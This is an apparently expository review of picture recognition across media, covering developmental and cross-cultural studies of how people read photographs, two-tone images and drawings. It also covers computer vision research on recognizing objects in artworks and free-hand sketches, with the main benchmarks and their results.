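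On the remaining trials the children changed their minds and gave both pictures the same name, but many of them had probably just copied the answer. When the researchers asked them to mark a feature, such as the bear's nose, on the photograph and then on the two-tone image, the children averaged 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. On easier practice pairs, such as a deer and a blurred copy of the same photograph, they scored 0.94.

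Two kinds of help did not reliably improve the children's scores. A second group was told that both pictures showed the same thing and scored 0.33, and a third group saw the photograph first and scored 0.32. Children scored 0.94 with two identical photographs, so they understood the task and could use a pen well enough to do it. Adults scored 0.95 on the two-tone pairs.

Milne, Lisi and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood*, tested this ability at later ages, in 72 children and 13 adults. Viewers watched a photograph fade into its two-tone version, in the same position on a touchscreen, and then touched two features of the object. Adults found the features equally well whether or not they had recognized the two-tone image before seeing the photograph. The photograph helped four- and five-year-olds significantly less. Only the 10-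 to 12-year-olds gained about as much from it as adults did.

When asked for a cowboy's hat, many of the younger children touched a hat-shaped patch elsewhere in the image. When asked for parts of a woman's face, many chose parts of a smaller face that the patches happened to form on her forehead. Adults never made this mistake on the images that had such a lookalike. Milne and colleagues take the children's mistakes as a sign that young children match local shapes instead of fitting them into the whole picture. They also tested three networks of older design, trained on ImageNet, and the best did about as well as the four- and five-year-olds did before seeing the photographs.

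In a two-tone image, a black patch may be fur, a shadow or part of the background, and the viewer has to work out which. A line drawing leaves the viewer much less to work out because the artist has left out the shadows. These results therefore don't show that a four-year-old can't recognize a drawn cat.

### People who grew up with few pictures

Missionaries and travellers told stories of people who could not recognize anything in a photograph. These stories made Goodman's view seem plausible, but they rarely include details of how the person was questioned or whether the person understood the question. The paper itself could also be a distraction. Some of the Me'en, who lived in a remote part of Ethiopia, responded to pages of pictures by feeling, smelling and tasting them.

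William Hudson's experiments in southern Africa, published in 1960, became the best-known systematic evidence on this question. His drawings show a hunter with a spear, an antelope nearby and an elephant, drawn small because it stands on a distant hill. On the paper, the elephant is between the hunter and the antelope. Hudson asked which animal was nearer to the hunter. Many viewers, particularly those with little schooling, chose the elephant.

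A viewer who says "the elephant" has recognized the elephant, so Hudson's study is not proof that people must learn to recognize pictures, though writers have sometimes cited it as such. Hochberg and Brooks remarked in 1962 that the study was about where things are in space, not what they are. It is doubtful even as a test of depth, because the elephant is nearer on the page, and someone who can see the hill as distant may still answer that way.

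Infants in industrial societies respond to some pictorial depth cues within their first year. Kaufmann, Maland and Yonas, in *Sensitivity of 5- and 7-month-old infants to pictorial depth information*, used a trapezoidal window frame, whose shape conflicts with its true angle when viewed with one eye. Its orientation seemed as ambiguous to 7-month-olds as it does to adults. Younger infants cannot judge depth from such cues, though Shuwairi (2007) notes that 3-month-olds already notice some combinations of line junctions and shading that adults use to see solid shape. If depth cues work this early, Hudson's viewers probably differed in how they understood a particular style of drawing and the question about it.

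Later researchers tested recognition directly. Jan Deręgowski and colleagues (1972) showed the Me'en large pictures of animals on cloth, a material they knew. Most people identified the animals, but often slowly. One viewer named a tail, a foot and horns before deciding that the animal was a waterbuck. In Papua New Guinea, John Kennedy and Abraham Ross (1975) showed outline drawings to the Songe, who had little experience of pictures. They could identify most drawings of familiar things. Both results support Hochberg and Brooks, but the Me'en's slowness suggests that recognizing pictures without practice may take effort. A test that records only the final answer would miss this.

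Yoon, Witthoft and colleagues (2014) studied both this question and the recognition of two-tone images in *Cultural Differences in Perceptual Reorganization in US and Pirahã Adults*. The Pirahã are hunter-gatherers in the Amazon who have no writing, maps or representational art of their own and see few photographs. Nine Pirahã adults looked at pictures of local animals and people and pointed to an eye or a person in each. They pointed correctly in 90.3% of the ordinary photographs. Several named a man they knew as soon as they saw his picture.

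The results for the two-tone images were very different. When the Pirahã failed to recognize a two-tone image alone but found the target in the photograph, they were then able to find it in the two-tone image only 31.6% of the time, even with both pictures in front of them. Eight American adults succeeded every time. The Americans might have pointed to the same spot on both cards, so the researchers cropped the two pictures differently for another ten, who still succeeded 94.2% of the time.

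The Pirahã adults had mature eyes and brains and a lifetime of spotting animals in a forest, so slow brain development can't explain their results. It may not fully explain those of American preschoolers either. Yoon and colleagues suggest that growing up among pictures, maps and writing builds "perceptual literacy", a practised skill in using one image to make sense of another. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because it comes from nine people who differ from Stanford students in many ways. But researchers can test its prediction that people with intermediate exposure to such materials should do better than the Pirahã and worse than the Americans.

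## Can a vision system recognize the same object in photographs and artworks?

People who have seen few pictures can still recognize most simple drawings, but the computer vision programs of the mid-2010s, which learned from photographs, failed on many artworks. *Cross-depiction problem* (Hall, Cai and colleagues, 2015) tried to explain why and compared several kinds of program. Newer systems have replaced nearly all of those programs, but the comparison also tested a more general idea, that the arrangement of an object's parts identifies it better than their appearance does.

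### Same object, different pixels

Hall and colleagues, who call all renditions "artwork", wanted to know which properties of an object stay the same when the medium changes. They thought teaching a program every style separately was a poor solution, because the range of possible styles is unlimited. A companion paper, *The Cross-Depiction Problem* (Cai, Corradi and colleagues, 2015), gives the example of a train. People recognize one in a colour photograph, a blur in a Turner painting and the silhouette on a British road sign, though the three images have almost nothing else in common.

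Both papers use Photo-Art-50, a collection from *Learning Graphs to Model Visual Objects across Different Depictive Styles* (Wu, Cai and Hall, 2014). It has 50 classes, including horses, beer mugs and headphones, with 90 to 138 pictures in each. About half the pictures are photographs. The researchers found the artworks by searching for phrases such as "horse cartoon" and "horse child drawing", then chose by hand the pictures in which the object was reasonably large. This makes the set easier than a museum's collection, where the object may be very small.

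To see how much the medium matters, Hall and colleagues scaled every picture to the same size and reduced its pixels to four numbers that kept most of the variation between pictures. They then measured distances between the average pictures of different classes. For example, they asked whether:

d(horse photos, horse artworks) > d(horse photos, Eiffel Tower photos)

Here d is the distance between two averages. Statements of this kind were true 67% of the time. If the medium made no difference, they should have been true about half the time at most.

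This test is crude because raw pixels record backgrounds as well as objects. Two photographs of different animals in a field share a lot of green, while a cartoon horse may be mostly white paper. Cai and colleagues also compared the overall statistics of the two halves, using a measure that is zero when they match. It was 0.466 for photographs and artworks, and between 0.047 and 0.292 for five pairs of photograph collections, such as webcam and Amazon pictures. Programs that could handle a change of camera therefore faced a larger difference here.

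### Training on photographs, testing on art

Hall and colleagues trained each program on 30 pictures per class, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over five random splits. The simplest programs used a "bag of words", which means they cut a picture into small patches, matched each patch to the nearest of 1,000 typical ones, and counted how often each typical patch occurred. Others used Fisher vectors, which record finer statistics about the patches. The neural network had already learned its features from ImageNet photographs, so the researchers trained only a simple classifier on top of them.

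| Method | Photos to photos | Photos to art | Art to art | Art to photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 84% | 44% | 74% | 64% |
| Fisher vectors | 87% | 47% | 77% | 66% |
| Deformable parts model | 88% | 68% | 83% | 78% |
| Multi-label graph | 85% | 83% | 89% | 83% |
| Neural network | 97% | 73% | 89% | 91% |

The headings give the training pictures first and the test pictures second. The bag-of-words row uses one common way of describing patches, and other ways of describing them scored from 29% to 50% on art after training on photographs. Programs designed to realign the features of the two media before classifying scored only 29% to 32%, while a plain classifier without realignment scored 36% in Cai and colleagues' version of the test.

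Most methods lost less performance when trained on art and tested on photographs than the other way round. Cai and colleagues suggest that photographs resemble one another, so a program can fit them too closely, whereas training on artworks makes it allow for more variation.

### A cat as eight parts

Apart from the network, the two methods whose performance dropped least both represent an object as an arrangement of parts. A deformable parts model has a template for the whole object and, in these experiments, eight smaller templates for its parts. Each template records the directions of edges. The program tries the templates at many places in a picture, adds up how well they match, and subtracts a penalty for each part that has moved from its usual position. A sketched cat with one ear too far to the left gets a slightly lower score but can still be recognized as a cat.

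Wu and colleagues' multi-label graph also has eight parts, but it compares every part with every other. Each part has two stored appearances, because an eye in a photograph and an eye in a cartoon may be too different for one template to cover both. In simplified notation, the score S for a possible match is:

S = Σᵢ wᵢ · max(sᵢ₁, sᵢ₂) + Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼ · rᵢⱼ

The terms sᵢ₁ and sᵢ₂ measure how well part i matches each of its two stored appearances, and the program keeps the better match. The term rᵢⱼ measures how well the distance and direction between parts i and j match the stored ones. The weights w, which the program learns from examples, control how much each part and relation counts. For example, a person's head gets a high weight because an arm is easy to confuse with an animal's foreleg. Matching was slow, taking nearly five minutes per test picture.

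After training on photographs, the graph scored 68% on art, only two points lower than on photographs and ten points higher than the neural network. The deformable parts model also scored 68% on art, while a bag of words with the same kind of edge features scored 29%.

But arrangement alone is a poor way to recognize objects. An earlier program that used only the structure of a picture was right about 20% of the time on a larger set of classes. Adding simple shapes such as circles and squares raised this to a little over 60%, which Hall and colleagues call unsatisfactory, though accuracy did not drop between media. They also point out that a zebra and a horse have the same layout and differ mainly in texture.

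Wu and colleagues' results also suggest that much of the benefit came from storing two appearances for each part. In a detection test, where a program has to find the object as well as name it, the full graph scored 0.891 out of 1. With one stored appearance per part it scored 0.711, well below the deformable parts model's 0.835, even though it still compared every pair of parts. Half the training pictures in that test were artworks, so there was something useful to store as a second appearance. The second appearance doesn't as easily explain the 83% after training on photographs alone.

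How consistently the graph model performs across photographs and art also depends on the task. When Cai and colleagues trained it on photographs and used it for detection, its score fell from 89% on photographs to 71% on art. The deformable parts model fell from 96% to 73%, so the two scored almost the same on art.

A year later, Sarvadevabhatla, Surya and colleagues (2016), in *SwiDeN*, trained a deeper neural network on both photographs and art. It had separate early layers for each, and a small extra network selected which to use. On the original split of Photo-Art-50, it scored 88.5% on art and 97.6% on photographs, compared with 89.1% and 90.3% for the graph. On a more balanced split, this design scored only 1.3 points higher on art than ordinary fine-tuning. So a network trained on artworks as well as photographs could roughly match the graph on art without being designed to look for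 eight parts. Modelling the layout probably did help programs trained without art, but the evidence comes from one fairly easy dataset, mostly in experiments by the people who built the graph.

### People in Picasso's paintings

Naming a picture's main object is easier than finding every object in it. A detector has to draw a box around each object, and a box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two cover. Detectors are usually scored by average precision. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects it finds. Average precision summarizes the trade-off between them as the detector accepts boxes it is less sure of. A perfect detector scores 100%.

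In *Detecting People in Cubist Art*, Ginosar, Haas and colleagues (2014) tested whether four detectors trained only on photographs could find people in 218 paintings by Picasso. Cubist painters break a body into pieces seen from several sides at once, so the paintings test whether a detector can tolerate rearranged parts. Eighteen people drew boxes around the human figures, and their typical boxes served as the correct answers.

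A deformable parts model did best, with 38% average precision on the paintings, compared with 41% on a standard set of photographs. This comparison overstates how well it handled paintings, because every painting contained a person who usually filled much of the canvas, so even a large box placed at random would often count as correct. Human viewers did far better than any detector, and most of them agreed closely about where the figures were.

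The same volunteers rated how lifelike each painting was. People and detectors both did worse as the figures became less lifelike, and the part-based detectors' decline was most like people's. Ginosar and colleagues take this as support for the theory that the brain represents objects by their parts, but the support is weak because almost any system does worse on harder pictures. The part-based detectors' lead over neural networks ended two years later, when YOLO, a network fine-tuned on photographs, scored 53% on the same paintings.

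### Boats are easier than chairs

Art historians who want to study how painters showed an object over the centuries first need to find paintings that contain it. *In Search of Art* (Crowley and Zisserman, 2015) trained classifiers on photographs of ten kinds of object and used them to rank 8,629 oil paintings by how likely each was to contain the object. Average precision, which measures the quality of a ranking, averaged 54.8% with neural network features and 38.1% with Fisher vectors.

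Scores varied widely around the average, depending on the object. The best network scored 87% on boats and 77% on trains, but only 43% on chairs and 38% on birds. Boats look much the same in paintings and photographs, while painted chairs differ in shape and style and are often surrounded by clutter. Birds can be tiny. Photographs of aeroplanes mostly show modern airliners, whereas the painted ones may be Spitfires, so a program may miss a painted Spitfire because the aeroplane is unfamiliar rather than because it is painted.

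These scores were already good enough for a search engine, where only the first results need to be right. Crowley and Zisserman built one that downloaded up to 200 photographs of whatever the user typed, trained a classifier on them and ranked 210,000 paintings, all in about seven seconds. They checked the top 50 results for 200 searches. For many different objects, most results were correct, and most of the correct ones were paintings that nobody had tagged with the object.

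*The State of the Art* (Crowley and Zisserman, 2014) had found a larger penalty for training on photographs. Hall and colleagues report that 98% of its top five results were correct after training on paintings, but only 66% after training on photographs. Small objects needed a different approach, so in *The Art of Detection*, Crowley and Zisserman trained classifiers on image regions instead of whole images.

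### People-Art

Artists draw people far more often than objects such as beer mugs, so a dataset of people can cover many more styles. *Detecting People in Artwork with CNNs* (Westlake, Cai and Hall, 2016) presented People-Art, which has photographs, cartoons and works from 41 art movements. Its art is still mostly Western, with no Chinese or Egyptian works and no stained glass.

Westlake and colleagues' best network scored 43% average precision after fine-tuning on photographs and 58% after fine-tuning on People-Art. It sometimes mistook animals for people or drew one box around several figures. Standard training leaves out most regions that contain no part of a person, and including them raised validation scores by four to nine points. They had expected a gain because the network would also train on artworks without people, and could learn not to treat a painterly style as a sign of a person.

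The researchers also tested how much of the photograph-trained network they could keep. They froze some of the early layers at their ImageNet weights and retrained the rest on art. Freezing the first three or four layers did not reduce performance, but freezing five or more made it fall quickly. The early layers respond to small local patterns, which are apparently similar enough in brushwork and photographs for the same weights to work on both.

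Westlake and colleagues also removed the grid that records where in a region each feature lies, and average precision on People-Art dropped to 40%. They see this as evidence that an object's structure stays the same across styles. The drop shows that a neural network can use layout without an explicit graph of parts. But removing the grid would probably hurt detection in photographs too, so the result doesn't show that layout matters more in art.

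### Are the features to blame?

By 2019 researchers had designed elaborate training methods to help networks handle unfamiliar styles. Boulton and Hall (2019), in *Artistic Domain Generalisation Methods are Limited by their Deep Representations*, argue that these methods address the wrong part of the problem. The last layer of a classifier turns features into scores for each class. Boulton and Hall set that layer of AlexNet, a 2012 network, to random numbers and kept it fixed. This gave each class an arbitrary direction, and the layers below had to learn features that pointed in that direction for pictures of the class.

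Boulton and Hall tested a network with a random layer on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They trained it on three of the styles and tested it on the fourth. It averaged 70.0% accuracy, compared with 67.7% for ordinary training and 70.0% and 72.6% for two elaborate methods. Because the random layer did about as well as an elaborate method, they reason that better ways of separating the classes would help little. They blame features that depend on texture and call for features that represent structure and shape.

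The layers below the random one kept learning, so the features changed too, and the experiment doesn't cleanly isolate them. The network also started from the trained ordinary network, so some of its gain may come from the extra training.

Results on Photo-Art-50 give a reason to doubt the strong version of the argument. A neural network's accuracy on art rose from 73% to 89% when its final classifier was trained on artworks instead of photographs, although its ImageNet features stayed the same. Those features must have held much of the information needed to tell the drawn objects apart. Westlake and colleagues' experiments with frozen layers are better evidence for Boulton and Hall, because in those experiments the later features did need retraining.

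In *Under Material Skin Lie the Bones of Identity*, Boulton and Hall attribute the failure to the borders that a system learns between classes. Training on photographs makes these borders precise in the region where photographs lie, but they become tangled when extended to the distant region of artworks. Boulton and Hall accepted that training on more artworks would help in principle, but thought that no one could collect enough of them or stop photographs from dominating. Their doubt seemed more reasonable before CLIP, which learned from captioned web images.

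### Newer systems

*Improving Object Detection in Art Images Using Only Style Transfer* (2021) reports 68% average precision on People-Art, ten points above the previous best. It uses style transfer, which repaints photographs in the style of an artwork. *Algorithmic Ways of Seeing* (2024) describes models trained on images and text as a great leap for detection in art, and as precise enough to use on museum collections.

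Detectors still have plenty of room to improve on harder tests. For *Smelly, Dense, and Spreaded*, Zinnen, Madhu and colleagues (2025) collected 4,712 artworks to help historians trace smells in European art. They labelled 139 kinds of object, including flowers, fruit, animals and smoking equipment. Their best detector, fine-tuned on about 4,300 of the artworks, reached 36.5% average precision under the same overlap rule as People-Art.

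This doesn't show that detection in art has worsened since 2016, because People-Art has only one class. When Zinnen and colleagues counted any flower as a match for any other flower, and did the same within other broad groups, the score rose to 57.8%. On a stricter measure that requires tighter boxes, the detector scored 40.3% on large objects and 12.2% on small ones. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in detecting tiny, overlapping objects and telling species apart, which would also be hard in photographs. Without matching photographs, no one can measure how much the paint adds to that difficulty.

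Current systems do better with a picture's main subject. GPT-5.4 and EfficientNetV2 named more than three-quarters of the stray renditions in ImageNet, choosing from a thousand classes rather than the fifty in Photo-Art-50. In *Artwork Interpretation with Vision Language Models* (2025), experts judged what three vision language models wrote about 38 artworks. The models recognized the content well, largely regardless of period or style. They had trouble when an artist broke with convention or used it ambiguously, and with symbolist paintings, where the viewer has to work out how the many separate elements fit together.

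## How are free-hand sketches collected and recognized?

Researchers can find paintings and cartoons through museums and image searches, but few people publish their free-hand sketches, so researchers who want many of them have to ask people to draw. How they ask affects what people draw. In *How Do Humans Sketch Objects?* (2012), Eitz, Hays and Alexa gave people only a word. Their collection is usually called TU-Berlin, after their university. In *The Sketchy Database*, Sangkloy, Burnell and colleagues showed each person a photograph first. Google collected its sketches through Quick, Draw!, an online game in which a program guesses what the player is drawing.

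| | TU-Berlin | Sketchy | Quick, Draw! |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | 20,000 | 75,471 | about 50 million |
| Categories | 250 | 125 | 345 |
| Prompt | a word | a word and a photograph | a word |
| Who drew | 1,350 paid online workers | 644 paid online workers | anyone who played |
| Median drawing time | 86 seconds | 85 seconds | about 10 seconds |
| Drawing ends when | the worker stops | the worker stops | the program guesses right, or after 20 seconds |

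### Drawing from a word or from a photograph

People given only a word to sketch tend to draw the easiest view. Sangkloy and colleagues found that 85% of the buses in the TU-Berlin collection are drawn directly from the side and none of the ducks are flying. They think these stock poses partly explain why the sketches are fairly easy for programs to recognize.

For Sketchy, a worker read the category name and pressed a button to see a photograph for two seconds. A noise pattern then covered the screen for one second to prevent workers from tracing an afterimage. Workers could look at the photograph again as often as they liked, but each time the canvas was cleared. The sketches show more varied poses than TU-Berlin's, and fewer of the rabbits have huge ears and teeth. The variety is limited, though, because the researchers had thrown out about two-thirds of the candidate photographs, many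 of them too hard for a novice to draw.

They also checked every sketch by hand, marking 64,560 as correct, 6,249 as ambiguous and 918 as errors. The rest showed the wrong pose or included unwanted scenery. They kept all the sketches in the collection, so a perfect score on the full set would be suspicious.

Sketchy was built to train networks that find a photograph from a sketch of it, and it was also used to test whether exact outlines could replace sketches in training. On 13 categories, a network trained on sketches ranked the right photograph first 35% of the time, compared with 11% for a network trained on object boundaries from a photograph collection. The wobbliness of sketched lines probably explains only part of this gap, since object boundaries also lack inner lines such as eyes and stripes.

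### A game against a classifier

The online game Quick, Draw! launched in 2016. A player has 20 seconds to draw a given word while a neural network trained on other players' drawings tries to guess it. A correct guess ends the round. By November 2018 players had made over a billion drawings, according to Google's *Introducing a Web Component and Data API for Quick, Draw!* (2018). Google's *The Quick, Draw! Dataset* describes the 50 million drawings that the company released. Each comes with the word, the player's country, the pen's path and a record of whether the game recognized the drawing.

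The stopping rule cuts many drawings short. Someone who starts a cat with the ears and whiskers may never get to draw the body. In *Billions of Sketches Reveal Hidden Cultural Variation in Human Concepts*, Pera, Martino and colleagues (2026) studied 2.6 billion drawings that the game had recognized, and half of them took less than 9.6 seconds. A missing leg in such a drawing doesn't mean the player thought legs were unimportant.

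*SEA* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured the probability a zero-shot classifier gave to the correct name, which averaged 0.29 on Quick, Draw! and 0.62 on TU-Berlin. The paper attributes the lower Quick, Draw! score to the game's early stop and time limit. This is plausible, but the study did not separate unfinished drawings from finished but hasty ones. *SEVA* (Mukherjee, Huey and colleagues, 2023) notes that no earlier collection systematically varied the amount of detail.

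The guessing network also favours familiar symbols. Because it learned from earlier players' drawings, it should recognize a similar drawing sooner than an original one. Researchers who keep only recognized drawings then discard the original ones, which makes the remaining set easier for any classifier they test. Players may also adapt. *Characterizing Variability in Shared Meaning through Millions of Sketches* (Lewis, Balamurugan and colleagues, 2021) describes earlier experiments in which pairs of people repeatedly drew the same things for each other. A drawing of a rabbit with a nose and whiskers would tend to shrink to two ears. Returning Quick, Draw! players have a similar reason to simplify, but neither Lewis's group nor Pera's measured whether they do.

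To measure how often the same forms recur, Pera and colleagues used an image network to group similar drawings of each word. They found a median of two groups per word. Doughnuts formed one group, while pizzas were drawn either whole or as a slice, and the slices most resembled drawings of triangles. The number of groups is a rough guide to how many ideas people have of an object, since fish also formed two groups just because some face left and others right.

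### Differences between countries

Lewis and colleagues compared 5.76 million of the drawings, covering 288 words and 20 countries. To measure similarity, they asked 267 people to rate pairs of drawings, then fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from simple quantities such as the distance between the lines and the difference in the number of strokes. Drawings were more similar between countries that were close together or had similar languages and cultures. The formula accounted for only 28% of the variation in the ratings, so it may have missed differences that a person would notice.

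Pera and colleagues found regional clusters too, including the English-speaking countries, South America and the post-Soviet states. Similarities between countries' drawings matched a survey of cultural values 32% better than similarities between the same words in the countries' languages did. The comparison slightly favors drawings because each country was assigned only one language, which gave Australia and the United States identical word-based links to Italy.

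*Fairness GAN* (2018) reports that the game's own network recognized drawings of power outlets well for Canadian and American players but poorly for British players, whose sockets look different. British players would therefore more often have gone on drawing outlets until time ran out, so the effect of the early stop probably did depend on who was playing, at least for this category, although Lewis and colleagues thought such an interaction unlikely. Pera and colleagues' set, which has no unrecognized drawings, would also lack many of the British sockets, so it may understate how much countries differ.

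People can produce identical drawings in different ways. Lamb, Ozair and colleagues (2019) mention in *SketchTransfer* that most Americans draw circles anticlockwise, while most people in Japan draw them clockwise. The direction changes the input to a program that records the pen's movement, but not to one that receives only the finished circle.

### From line directions to Sketch-a-Net

Eitz and colleagues' program recognized sketches from the finished drawing and ignored the pen's movements. It described each small patch of a sketch by the directions of its lines, then counted how often typical patches appeared, a method called a bag of words. After training on sketches, it correctly named 56% of test sketches, compared with 0.4% for guessing and 73.1% for people. By 2014, Fisher vectors had raised the machine score to 68.9%.

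*Sketch-a-Net that Beats Humans* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2015) then presented a neural network designed for sketches. A network's first layer slides small windows, called filters, over the picture. In a sketch, an eye and a button are both just circles, without the texture that can distinguish them in a photograph. Yu and colleagues therefore used filters 15 pixels wide, so that each would cover more of the surrounding drawing. Networks for photographs were moving towards filters 3 pixels wide at the time.

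To include stroke order, they divided each sketch's strokes into early, middle and late groups. The network received six images at once: each group alone, two combinations of two groups, and the whole sketch. People often draw the main outline first and details later, so the early image of an alarm clock might show only its round body. The network could learn how much weight to give each stage.

Finally, they trained five copies of the network on sketches blurred to different degrees. Each copy turned a sketch into 512 numbers, which makes 2,560 in all. To classify a new sketch, the program compared its numbers x₁ with those of each training sketch, x₂:

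r(x₁, x₂) = log [ P(x₁, x₂ | same category) / P(x₁, x₂ | different categories) ]

A high r means that the two sets of numbers are more likely to come from the same category than from different ones. The answer was the most common category among the five training sketches with the highest r.

| System | Accuracy on TU-Berlin |
|---|---|
| AlexNet, a photograph network, retrained on sketches | 68.6% |
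| One Sketch-a-Net, finished drawings only | 72.2% |
| One Sketch-a-Net with stroke order | 72.6% |
| Five Sketch-a-Nets with stroke order | 74.9% |
| People | 73.1% |

Stroke order, the most original part of the design, added 0.4 points. The system passed people only when the five networks worked together.

Results from Sangkloy and colleagues soon challenged Yu and colleagues' conclusion that sketches need specially designed networks. They took an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet photographs, fine-tuned it on TU-Berlin and reached 77.3%. GoogLeNet, a deeper photograph network, reached 80.9%. Sangkloy and colleagues trained on 90% of the sketches, whereas Yu and colleagues had used two-thirds, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, AlexNet had previously scored below Sketch-a-Net and now scored above it, without being redesigned for sketches. Features learned from photographs are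 evidently useful for sketches, provided that labelled sketches are available to adapt them.

### Following the pen

A sketch can also be given to a network as a list of pen movements instead of an image. Ha and Eck (2017), in *A Neural Representation of Sketch Drawings*, converted Quick, Draw! sketches to this form to train a network to draw. They removed points that barely changed the shape of a line and recorded each remaining point as an offset (Δx, Δy) from the one before. If y increases downwards, the two sides of a cat's pointed ear might be (10, −20) and (10, 20), wherever the ear is on the page.

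A recurrent network reads such a list one movement at a time and keeps a running summary, h. In its simplest form:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the current movement, hₜ₋₁ is the summary so far, and W, U and b are weights adjusted during training. The function tanh keeps every number between −1 and 1. After the last movement, a final layer turns the summary into a score for each category. During a long drawing, the summary can lose information about the early strokes. Two lines that touch on the page may also be far apart in the list.

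*Sketch-R2CNN* (2018) combined both approaches. Its recurrent network gives each point on the pen's path a weight, the program draws the weighted lines as an image, and an image network classifies the result. With ResNet-50 as the image network, it did slightly better on TU-Berlin than ResNet-50 alone, which was pretrained on ImageNet and Quick, Draw! and scored 82.1%. With the strokes in random order, the combined system scored 82.8%, slightly below its score with the true order, so most of its small advantage must have come from something other than stroke order.

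Transformers, which have largely replaced recurrent networks, compare every point with every other point directly. The weight that point i gives to point j is:

aᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d)

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SketchGraphNet*, turn each sketch into a graph, a set of points joined by links. Their network passes information between linked points and also compares points across the whole drawing, using lists of numbers computed from each point with learned weights. The tip of one ear can thus affect how the network represents the other ear, however many strokes separate them. The researchers trained and tested the network on 3.44 million sketches in 344 categories.

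*InkFM* (2025), which presents a model for handwritten notes, reports scores on Quick, Draw! of 85.6% for a transformer trained from scratch and 88.3% for Sketch-BERT, an earlier pretrained transformer. Its own model beat both after fine-tuning. *SketchMamba* (2026) reports 94.9%, but on a test with only 58 categories. A transformer of similar size got the same score on that test, and recurrent and simpler networks scored between 88.3% and 93.4%.

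A network's accuracy on finished drawings can also hide that it is almost useless on unfinished ones, as *SketchMamba* shows. The paper compares two versions of its network, one trained to classify a drawing after every pen movement and the other only at the end. Their accuracies on finished drawings were within 0.04 points of each other. On a measure of accuracy over the whole course of a drawing, where 1 is perfect, the first version scored 0.706 and the second 0.074.

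### What "better than humans" meant

Sketch-a-Net scored 1.8 points higher than people, but it had trained on about 53 labelled sketches from each category, all from the same collection as the test sketches. People chose among the same 250 names using what they already knew about objects and drawings.

TU-Berlin has separate labels for seagull, pigeon, flying bird and standing bird. The network's average accuracy on these four categories was 42.5%, compared with 24.8% for people. Someone who recognized a bird every time and then picked one of the four labels at random would score 25%. People were right about seagulls 2.5% of the time, because most of them gave the name of another kind of bird.

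Only the network had examples of how the collection's workers usually drew when the prompt was "seagull". Those examples help because a flying seagull is also a flying bird, so no detail of the drawing settles which label is correct. Yu and colleagues take the difference as a sign that the network captured finer details than people do, which may also be true. These four categories account for about a sixth of the network's overall lead.

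TU-Berlin has other such pairs, such as panda and teddy bear, or monitor and TV. *Deep Embedding using Bayesian Risk Minimization with Application to Sketch Recognition* (2018) mentions that Schneider and Tuytelaars picked out 160 categories that people can recognize unambiguously. A comparison on those categories would measure object recognition more than label guessing.

People were still clearly better than networks at matching a sketch to the particular photograph it was based on. Sangkloy and colleagues had participants search 1,250 photographs for the one that matched each sketch, and the participants found it 54% of the time. The best network, trained on tens of thousands of matching pairs, ranked the correct photograph first 37% of the time.

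### Recognizing sketches without training on them

Nearly all the machine scores so far came from systems trained on labelled sketches, which can learn the usual symbols for a cat directly. A network trained only on photographs has a different task, because it must recognize a sketched cat from what it learned about how real cats look.

Lamb and colleagues measured both abilities on the same drawings. Their labelled photographs came from CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes such as cat, ship and truck. They shrank Quick, Draw! sketches to the same size and matched them to nine of the classes, since the game has no deer. They tested on 22,500 sketches, on which random guessing would be right 11% of the time.

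| Training | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Labelled photographs, standard network | 23.3% |
| Labelled photographs, best method | 38.7% |
| Labelled photographs and unlabelled sketches, best method | 58.9% |
| Labelled sketches | 87.3% |

Most of the improvement from 23.3% to 38.7% came from instance normalization, which raised accuracy to 35.8% by itself. It adjusts the network's responses to each picture so that they have the same average and spread, which removes some of the difference between a dark, busy photograph and a nearly white page. Another method, mixup, trains the network on blends of two photographs, each labeled with its proportions, such as "70% cat, 30% truck". Mixup did not improve accuracy further when combined with instance normalization.

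For the third row, the network also trained on 90,000 sketches without their labels. One method trains a second network to tell photographs from sketches using the main network's features, while the main network learns features that make this impossible. Used with instance normalization alone, this method lowered accuracy to 30.3%. Realigning the features of photographs and art had similarly failed to help on Photo-Art-50. The best result combined the method with several others that discourage changes in the network's output when a sketch changes slightly. A similar combination had nearly closed the gap between a collection of photographed digits and a collection of handwritten ones.

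The 87.3% in the last row shows that the drawings, though tiny, hasty and unfinished, contain enough information to separate the nine classes most of the time. The networks trained on photographs did poorly because they had not learned to find that information.

The test somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of recognizing sketches. Lamb and colleagues counted drawings of lions and tigers as cats, and penguins and flamingos as birds. A network that learned "cat" from photographs of pets could fail on a drawn lion because it is a lion rather than because it is a drawing. CIFAR-10 is also small, and its blurry images barely show the shape of an ear, which is often the only clear difference between a drawn cat and a drawn dog. The network trained only on photographs did best on planes, trucks and ships. Unlabelled sketches helped most with the animals, but even the best network that used them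 confused cats with dogs, and dogs with horses.

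## What do PACS and DomainNet measure?

The networks in *SketchTransfer* had to transfer directly from photographs to sketches. PACS and DomainNet cover several media, so researchers can train a network on photographs, paintings and cartoons, for example, and then test it on sketches. Researchers use both datasets mainly to compare training methods, but the scores depend at least as much on what the network learned beforehand from ImageNet or the web.

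### Seven classes in four media

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced PACS in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because they thought the existing tests were too easy. Those tests treated photographs from different cameras or collections as separate domains. They argued that anyone who needs a better classifier for such photographs can take more of them, but there may never be enough sketches, or pictures in a given art style, to train one.

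PACS stands for photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. Its 9,991 images show dogs, elephants, giraffes, guitars, horses, houses and people. The paintings and cartoons come from Google Images, the sketches from TU-Berlin and Sketchy, and the photographs from Google Images, Sketchy and Caltech256. *Fuse and Attend* (2022) lists 1,670 photographs, 2,048 paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches. Sketches are therefore the largest group, although they are supposedly scarce.

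*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the usual way to test with PACS, which is to leave out one domain at a time. To test on sketches, Li and colleagues pooled the 6,062 photographs, paintings and cartoons. They took a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on nine-tenths of the pool, and used the other tenth to choose which version to keep. Then they tested that version on all the sketches. They repeated this with each of the other domains left out and averaged the four accuracies.

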